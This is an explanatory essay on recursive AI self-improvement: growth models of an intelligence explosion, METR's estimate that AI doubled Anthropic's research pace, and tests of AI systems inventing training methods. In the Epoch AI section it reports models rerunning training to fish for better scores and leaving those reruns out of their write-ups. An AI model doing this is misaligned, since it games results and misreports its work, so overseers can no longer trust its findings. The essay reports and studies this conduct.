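There are good arguments both that better research can make up for limited compute and that it can't. A careful researcher can choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but an idea about training remains a guess until somebody trains a model with it. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula and got opposite results. The basic version implied that researchers and compute could replace each other, while the version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments implied that they could not.

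Four companies over eleven years provide at most 44 observations, and fewer in practice, since Anthropic and DeepSeek did not exist for most of the period. Laboratories also tended to hire people and buy chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what either would have achieved alone. Still, the disagreement between the two versions shows that the argument depends on how large experiments must be. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, better algorithms reduce the compute each one takes, and a fixed stock of chips can run more of them every month. If a useful experiment has to use a fixed share of the compute that trains a leading model, the number those chips can run stays the same.

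Forethought gives several reasons to think that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from trial runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear, or they could work on prompts and tools, which need little compute to test. But Forethought also says that growing computing power let researchers look for algorithms that work only at scales nobody had tried before, where there were still easy discoveries to make. If the supply of chips were fixed, there would be no new scales to explore, and ideas might run out faster than they ever have.

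Taking all this into account, Forethought lowers its best-guess range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. The middle of the new range is close to the line between a fizzle and an explosion.

### Why infinity needs ever shorter loops

So far, every p above 1 has made A reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes partly from writing the speed of growth as a power of A. Suppose instead that dA/dt = A × log A. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The percentage growth rate then keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes any exponential curve, but it stays finite at every date. Starting from 2, it has 45 digits after five units of time.

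If a measure of AI capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on indefinitely, it would eventually outgrow every exponential but still be finite on every date. Many people who saw the first few months would conclude that it was heading for infinity and mistake it for the start of a singularity.

A larger problem for singular growth is that the equations assume continuous improvement, with every tiny gain speeding up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The squeal grows in steps because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again. Those steps are too short to hear, but in AI research they can last for months.

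If p = 2, which is far above the threshold, and k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, then A reaches infinity after exactly one year in the continuous model. If instead each new generation takes a year and adds A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount.

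Ord turns this into a theorem. In a model that advances in steps, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even though there are infinitely many of them.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if capability multiplies by a larger factor each time. If the generations shrink slightly faster than that, they can add up to a finite total, and capability can then reach infinity within that time even if the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

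Yudkowsky's four-year countdown, in which AI researchers keep doubling their own speed, satisfies both conditions. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had worked out the same kind of example in 1985:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast, and the end of the fourth year is less than two days away. Infinitely many doublings remain, and they all have to happen before then.

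Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, about as long as it takes to train a leading model. The first four doublings go as before, and after 3.75 years computers are 16 times as fast. From then on speed doubles four times a year, which makes computers 16 times faster every year. Growth is exponential again, so there is no singularity. But after ten years computers are more than 500 million times as fast, whereas doubling every two years would have made them 32 times as fast.

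Ord thinks a floor of this kind is likely. Some loops are very short, since an AI system can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and soon stop helping if the underlying model stays the same. Better training takes months, and a successor to today's best chip-printing machines could take decades. Forethought replies that laboratories could shorten their training runs. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could make the next run a third as long and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Companies in a race would also have a strong reason to finish sooner. Both points show that the generation time can fall far enough for a very fast explosion, but a singularity requires it to fall towards zero.

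So Ord expects any intelligence explosion to go through several stages. At first, capability grows exponentially at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much steeper than before, and it levels off as improvements become scarce. Most accounts of the singularity describe only the faster-than-exponential stage, as if it never ended.

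Reaching infinity wouldn't always be dramatic, either. The average time between failures, a common measure of reliability, becomes infinite when a machine gets 100% of its tasks right. Ord applies this to a popular measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that a system can complete. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience.

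### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Forethought's r describes a laboratory where AI already does all the research. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the fall in the price of solar power, assessed the loop's apparent strength on present data. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) concluded in September that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He still expects very rapid AI progress, and he warns that he may be wrong, as forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

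His chart of the loop's strength cites a paper by the Elasticity Institute, a recently formed group of economists that includes Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) describes the paper as a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* lets readers explore the models and play a game based on them.

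Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold closely related to the economists' and gives it a convenient form. Epidemiologists ask how many people each patient infects, because an outbreak grows if the number is above 1. Burtsev's number for AI works the same way:

R = (boost to later research × share that gets through) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

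The boost is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research. Only a share of it reaches the next system, because some is lost when, for example, people can't review the AI's results fast enough or an idea fails in testing. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next round. When AI does all the research and nothing is lost, R equals λ ÷ β, which is Forethought's r.

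If a loop has to become five to ten times as strong to reach 1, its R is now between 0.1 and 0.2. This estimate and Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 could both be true. Suppose that r would be 1.4 in a fully automated laboratory, but that only a seventh of the possible boost gets through today because people still do much of the work. R is then 0.2, and the loop is five times too weak, as Naam says. R would reach 1 once about five-sevenths of the boost got through, even if ideas stayed just as hard to find.

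Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reduces Naam's case to four arguments, and this distinction affects how much each one proves. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. This is good evidence that the loop is weak now, but it doesn't show how strong the loop will be when AI can handle longer pieces. Naam also argues that faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. Any β above zero implies this, and a loop can still run away if λ is larger than β. The same applies to a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which indicates that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

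Naam argues that each increase in AI capability produces a smaller speed-up. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, he extends this argument to large groups of AI agents working in parallel, which he thinks add much less than their admirers suppose. In Jones's model, this is a claim about λ, the numerator of r. If λ is 0.75, a million times as many researchers make research go about 32,000 times as fast. If λ is 0.3, research goes only 63 times as fast, and r falls below 1 unless β is also under 0.3. Forethought's method of estimating r captures crowding among human researchers, but copies of one AI system may crowd each other either more or less than people do.

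Naam's remaining argument is that AI progress shows no sign of speeding up. Garicano and Imas, who share his doubts about an explosion, find that it has sped up, and METR reported in November that research at Anthropic had accelerated, mostly because of AI. Even if Naam were right about the trend, Burtsev shows that it would be weak evidence against a runaway loop, because a loop that has only just crossed the threshold looks like ordinary progress for some time. Fast progress doesn't prove that a loop has crossed the threshold either, because in Burtsev's basic model more chips and staff speed up research without changing R.

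The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes on the other side of the debate, expects the loop to strengthen abruptly. He argues that AI research is like mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. Both fields let a machine practise on thousands of problems with answers it can check, and both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring subjects. If Patel is right, we can't predict much about next year's loop by measuring today's. But checking an idea for training a leading model may take a great deal of compute, unlike checking a proof, so the comparison works best if small experiments are good enough.

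Measuring the loop inside one company could also underestimate R. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 units of further improvement there and, through published papers, shared software or departing staff, 0.5 units at the other. Each laboratory's own R is 0.6, well below the threshold. But if both start with one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next round, and the combined loop runs away. Burtsev proves that this can happen in a network of any size, so it would matter whether Naam's inputs describe one company or the whole industry.

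Measuring r in a laboratory where AI does the research with a fixed stock of chips would do most to settle the dispute. Here r is the number of times software improves twofold when research effort doubles and compute doesn't. It can't be estimated from past data, because people and chips increased together. A company could measure it by giving several teams the same compute and different amounts of AI labour, then comparing how much each team improved a model. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for targeted tests over more arguments from weak data. A result of 0.2 would support Naam even for a fully automated laboratory, while a result of 2 would mean that his low figure mostly reflects work that AI can't do yet.

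One such test wouldn't be enough, since r could change as software improves. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited range can prove that a loop will or won't reach infinity. Companies would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether r was rising or falling.

They would also have to record how long each generation took. Burtsev finds that however much research a laboratory does, a small head start can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle. If R is 2, the head start can at most double in a year when a cycle takes a year, but it can grow up to sixteenfold when a cycle takes three months. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, both for the long first stage of training and for the later stage when models practise on problems with checkable answers.

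## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Nobody has measured r in a laboratory where AI does all the research. But companies record how fast their models improve, and Anthropic let staff from METR, an outside organization, work there and study its records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. METR also thought that AI had become the main cause of the speed-up.

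### What METR found

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

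The public part of the evidence relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the company had made roughly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Other ways of doing the calculation gave other answers:

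| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty about the real speed-up. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The same problem arose with Felten's chess ratings. If a step from 150 to 160 on the index is really smaller than a step from 130 to 140, ability may not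 be rising twice as fast even when the score is.

METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the later rise is only a correction, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a time before late 2025, which would make any later improvement look larger.

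METR's staff also relied on evidence beyond the index, but readers can't see most of it. "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative," METR wrote. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

So the public has to rely on METR's account for most of the case. METR is more credible than an AI executive because it has less to gain from the answer and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and METR's team was not unanimous. METR also says much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not settle the question.

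### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can make faster progress because it buys more chips, hires more people or has a good idea. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be improving 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress is really only 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI still caused 80% of the increase, AI adds only about a third to the old pace.

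The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, though both could be right about their own teams.

### From twice the progress to ten times the work

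A doubling may sound modest next to talk of a singularity. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a much larger speed-up of the people who do the research, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument makes four assumptions:

1. **Progress has doubled because of AI.** If AI caused only part of the increase, the later figures shrink.
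2. **Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and training compute is growing no faster than before.** Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of all growth, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
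3. **Finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, and AI increases only the work.** In the simplest formula that economists use for this, the speed of discovery is the square root of work times compute. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the work.
4. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the doubled pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks, the four to nine has become about ten.

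Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that it is as if each researcher thought, read and typed ten times as fast, living through ten days for every day outside. That is more than nine assistants per researcher would usually achieve, because ten people rarely do ten times the work of one. She therefore doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

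The figure of ten is only as reliable as the doubling it starts from, and squaring makes any error larger. This table applies her formulas to the range of speed-ups that would not have surprised METR, leaving out her last adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Past growth that came from algorithms | Work needed if progress is 1.3 times as fast | If 2 times | If 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
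| Half | 2.6 times | 9 times | 25 times |
| Two thirds | 2.1 times | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| Four fifths | 1.9 times | 5.1 times | 12 times |

Anthropic has since given some information about the share that came from algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders have usually guessed too high. If "dominated" means something like four fifths, doubling progress requires about five times the work rather than nine, before allowing for harder ideas.

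Kaplan's account also supports the believers' case by attributing progress to better algorithms as well as more chips. If most progress came from buying chips, a loop in which AI improves algorithms couldn't carry it far. But the account doesn't show that AI caused the gains, since people made most of the algorithmic progress of recent years. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

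Cotra's square root assumes that work can make up for scarce compute moderately well, with an elasticity of substitution (described in the previous section) of 1. If the elasticity were 2, making discoveries 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take only about five to six times the work. If it were 0.5, no amount of extra work could more than double the speed of discovery. So if METR is right and AI labour is behind the change, chips probably don't limit research as tightly as in the most pessimistic models. That wouldn't follow for a company that had also given its researchers many more chips for experiments.

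As a check, Cotra points to Anthropic's employees, who estimated in October that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. The agreement adds little support, because the figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, because it had few respondents and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised that survey.

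### Eight times as much code

We can also estimate the speed-up from what researchers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. But Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher speaking for himself and not for METR, has worked out how much we can still infer from the figure.

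Kwa treats a researcher's output as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If the two matter equally and AI increases only the code, by a factor of eight, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The speed-up comes out at nearly threefold whether or not extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking. If it can't, researchers would spend less of the day coding, so an eightfold rise in code would mean that AI had made each hour of coding far more productive. The hours they saved would go into thinking, and total output would rise a good deal. If code is a good substitute for thinking, researchers would code nearly all day, so part of the eightfold rise would come from the longer hours, and AI would have improved each hour by less.

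The eightfold figure is the weak point. In an earlier METR trial, programmers given AI tools wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task. Dividing eight by 1.8, near the middle of that range, gives 4.4 times as much real code and a speed-up of about 2.1. If half of that code is also barely worth having, the speed-up falls to about 1.5. Kwa grants that people now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Some of the code is also for products, such as Anthropic's coding tools, and doesn't contribute to research.

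People may also code more because it has become more fun. Developers in the same trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. That was in early 2025, with much weaker models and people who had little practice using them, but the result is still a good reason not to trust anyone's sense of their own speed.

Kwa still thinks that AI coding tools alone have probably more than doubled researchers' output. If between half and two thirds of past growth came from algorithms, Cotra's formulas convert his figure of 2.8 into overall progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. That is below METR's estimate of two, but Kwa's data come from the spring, and he left out any help that AI gives with thinking. Estimates from researchers' output and from finished models therefore both suggest that AI has had some effect, but it is still unclear whether the effect is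 large.

### What the companies report

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, working alone, completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching over a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models for users. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI in a day.

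If agents did 46% of a researcher's work without taking any of the researcher's time, the researcher would have only the remaining 54% to do and would be about 1.9 times as fast. Real gains could be smaller, since somebody has to check the results, and researchers presumably give agents the tasks that suit agents. They could also be larger, because an agent that can't finish a task alone may still save a person hours on it. The doubling since March is more informative than the 46%, because it shows how quickly the human share of such tasks is shrinking.

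Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

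This is the best evidence against treating AI-written code as a measure of acceleration. A company can have AI write most of its code and still improve its models no faster than before.

In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI systems that help people design, train and debug the next ones.

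The two statements can both be true. A company can release models more often without improving them faster. And if ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing much of the research while only keeping progress at its old pace. Without it, DeepMind's progress might have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also have seen something in November that wasn't in the October figures, or he may have been talking up his company.

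Anthropic's position depends on a threshold in its safety policy, which it meets when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

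The filing is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't count as another measurement alongside METR's. Cotra read METR's assessment and thought observed progress had already passed the threshold.

### Shares for sale and tests with answers

Eryk Salvaggio, who writes about AI and culture, points out that METR's assessment appeared two weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. An investor who believes that a company's product is about to start improving itself will pay more for the shares. Salvaggio also describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

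This is a good reason to discount what Anthropic says, but the company's earlier statements don't look like simple hype. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that a confidential version gave a best estimate of just under twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

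So in August, the public heard less about acceleration than the company's own figures supported. A safety threshold gives a company a reason to play down its progress, and a share sale gives it a reason to play it up. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason was stronger at a given time. Google reported no speed-up, even though its shareholders would also like to hear about self-improving AI.

Salvaggio's objection to the benchmarks is harder to answer. Computers can check the answers to most benchmarks, and the later stage of training rewards models for answers of that kind. Models could therefore get better at the benchmarks without getting better at the other things research requires.

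Independent evidence suggests that the recent acceleration is narrower than it looks. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability. Three showed clear acceleration, but all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed none. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies had not been training for. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, so it could have missed a modest change.

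Anthropic's own tests show a similar difference. When the company has a new model speed up training code, it sets the goal and the scoring method in advance. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. To test judgement, the company took 129 moments in real work when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest the next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Judgement improved much more slowly, and the test only compared models with people who were already going wrong.

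The company replies that judgement may matter less than critics think. If most progress comes from trial and error, an AI that excels at well-specified work can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the direction. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the case that matters most for what happens next.

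### A faster pace or a rising one

People who agreed that AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress could still disagree about whether this was the start of an intelligence explosion. The speed-up would compound only if the improved AI then raised the pace again. Electric power tools made carpenters much faster, but carpenters then kept working at the new speed.

Suppose that an index used to rise 15 points a year and then rose 30 points in the year to October 2026. At least three things could have happened, and they look identical so far:

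| What happened | Points gained since October 2025, by October 2026 | By October 2027 | By October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually good model, then the old pace | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| The pace doubled and stays there | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| The pace doubles every year | 30 | 90 | 210 |

It has become less likely that one unusually good model explains Anthropic's speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in pace before or after. The newer unreleased models that METR included don't fit that explanation, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

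It is still unclear whether the pace has doubled and will stay there or will keep rising. An earlier near-doubling didn't compound. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method, and it mainly led to faster but steady growth. METR's starting period begins just before that change, so the doubling it reports comes mostly on top of the earlier one.

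Cotra counters that if ideas are getting harder to find, even holding research at double its earlier pace requires AI to help researchers more every month. The staff polls roughly fit this pattern of growing help. The median estimate in March was about four times as much output, and the average in October was about twelve times as fast, though the company asked different people in different ways. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, simply extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

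More months of scores would help, if they include unreleased models. In its April study, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each record and tested how well they predicted the next six months. One of the curves was hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across the three measures that had accelerated, but several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. Repeating the test every few months should distinguish them, because their predictions diverge over time. However, the scores are becoming less dependable. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

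The test would have to track individual companies as well as the industry. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* illustrates why with OpenAI's revenue, which was growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's, which was growing tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, their combined growth rate rose towards tenfold, although neither company's own growth was speeding up. An index of the best model from any company could mislead in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

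Knowing what goes into the research would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September that laboratories publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their compute. If progress sped up while compute for experiments grew no faster than before, AI labour would be the more likely cause. Kaplan and OpenAI have since published records of how well their models predict text before the later stage of training, which uses checkable problems. Faster improvement in these predictions would be hard to attribute to practice on benchmarks, but steady improvement would prove little, because so much recent progress comes from the later stage.

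The most direct test would be to give three similar teams the same chips but different generations of AI. The first team would use the newest model, the second last year's, and the third the model from the year before. If the big gain came from having a competent coding agent at all, the first two teams should do about equally well. If each generation adds more to the pace of research than the one before, the gap between the first and second teams should be larger than the gap between the second and third. Laboratories would have to assign the tasks, because developers in recent trials have withheld the tasks they most wanted to use AI for, which are the ones where a difference would show.

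## Can AI systems invent better ways to build AI?

A laboratory can speed up by letting AI write code and run experiments while people supply the ideas. But Good's loop eventually requires the machines themselves to find better ways of building machines. At the end of 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that this had never happened. He wrote that no system had shown sustained self-improvement, and that every experiment designed to test the idea had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. He added that people had thought of every major advance in model design since 2023.

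His evidence doesn't support such a sweeping claim. He cites OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose performance he says stops improving after a few extra steps of reasoning. But reasoning longer about a question doesn't change the model, so this isn't a cycle of self-improvement. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose almost fivefold. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models got close to it.

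Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, make the claim easier to test by using "improver" to mean the procedure that proposes changes, tries them and decides which to keep. Like Zhang and colleagues, they point out that a system can keep getting better while its improver stays the same, and that this alone isn't recursive self-improvement. So it matters both whether AI can discover better training methods and whether those discoveries make it better at discovering more. Most experiments so far test only the first.

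### Matching what people found

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether models could match a discovery they had never seen. The discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a method used in the later stage of training to help a model learn from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were each given 3,000 chip-hours and a strong existing method to beat. They worked without internet access and had to do everything from thinking of an idea to analysing the results.

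On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%, apparently by copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their findings. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the one that scored best. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Reruns can produce a better score because training results vary by chance. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of twenty runs will look almost two points better than the average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. In a self-improvement loop, somebody would have to catch every such false discovery before it went into the next model.

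Owen and Bye compared the models with one successful paper, not with people who had the same chips and the same task. Many researchers were presumably trying to improve training at the time, and most of them didn't find SDPO either, so the 15% doesn't show how the models compare with a typical researcher. The models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. Surprisingly, newer models that probably had the paper in their training data still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

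Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports a longer test that produced much better results. The company used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the best human entry took 2,600. Prime Intellect tested 18 AI models over 153 runs, each with eight powerful chips and no internet access. It told the agents that a better recipe existed, but not what it was.

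| Model | Share of the gap to the human record closed after one day | Share closed by its best run | Length of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 kept finding improvements for more than a week, which doesn't fit the quick plateau El Louadi describes. But returns diminished steeply. It saved 280 steps on the first day and took about seven and a half more days to save another 284. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones in the published literature.

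Nearly all the models found the same good ideas, but the best ones ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or took their own programming errors as proof that it didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped together. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much results vary by chance, and the runs in which agents measured the variation themselves were concentrated near the top of the table.

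### What an agent's money buys

METR has studied the cost of this kind of progress, using a version of the contest that counts training time instead of steps. From interviews with two leading human contributors, it estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each over five days. Agents tend to find cheap improvements early and then run out of them, so METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

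Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, about $3,300. Two older models had none, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR measured them again. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its agents wasted a lot of money on experiments.

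The shape of the curve matters more than the dollar figures. METR compares the search for improvements to picking apples. If an agent can reach only some of the apples, it will pick those quickly, and a second copy of the same agent won't help much. This weakens the case for an explosion driven by hundreds of thousands of copies. A better model may reach more apples, though, and METR's runs didn't include Fable 5.

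### Goals that come with a score

AI agents have done best when people had already defined the goal as a numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Opus 4.8 at Anthropic to tackle ten known faults of AI models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who trick a model into harmful answers. For each fault, five agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent half an hour training a small model with it, checked the score and tried again, for up to two days. The best methods closed the gap to a perfect score by amounts ranging from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a goal. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

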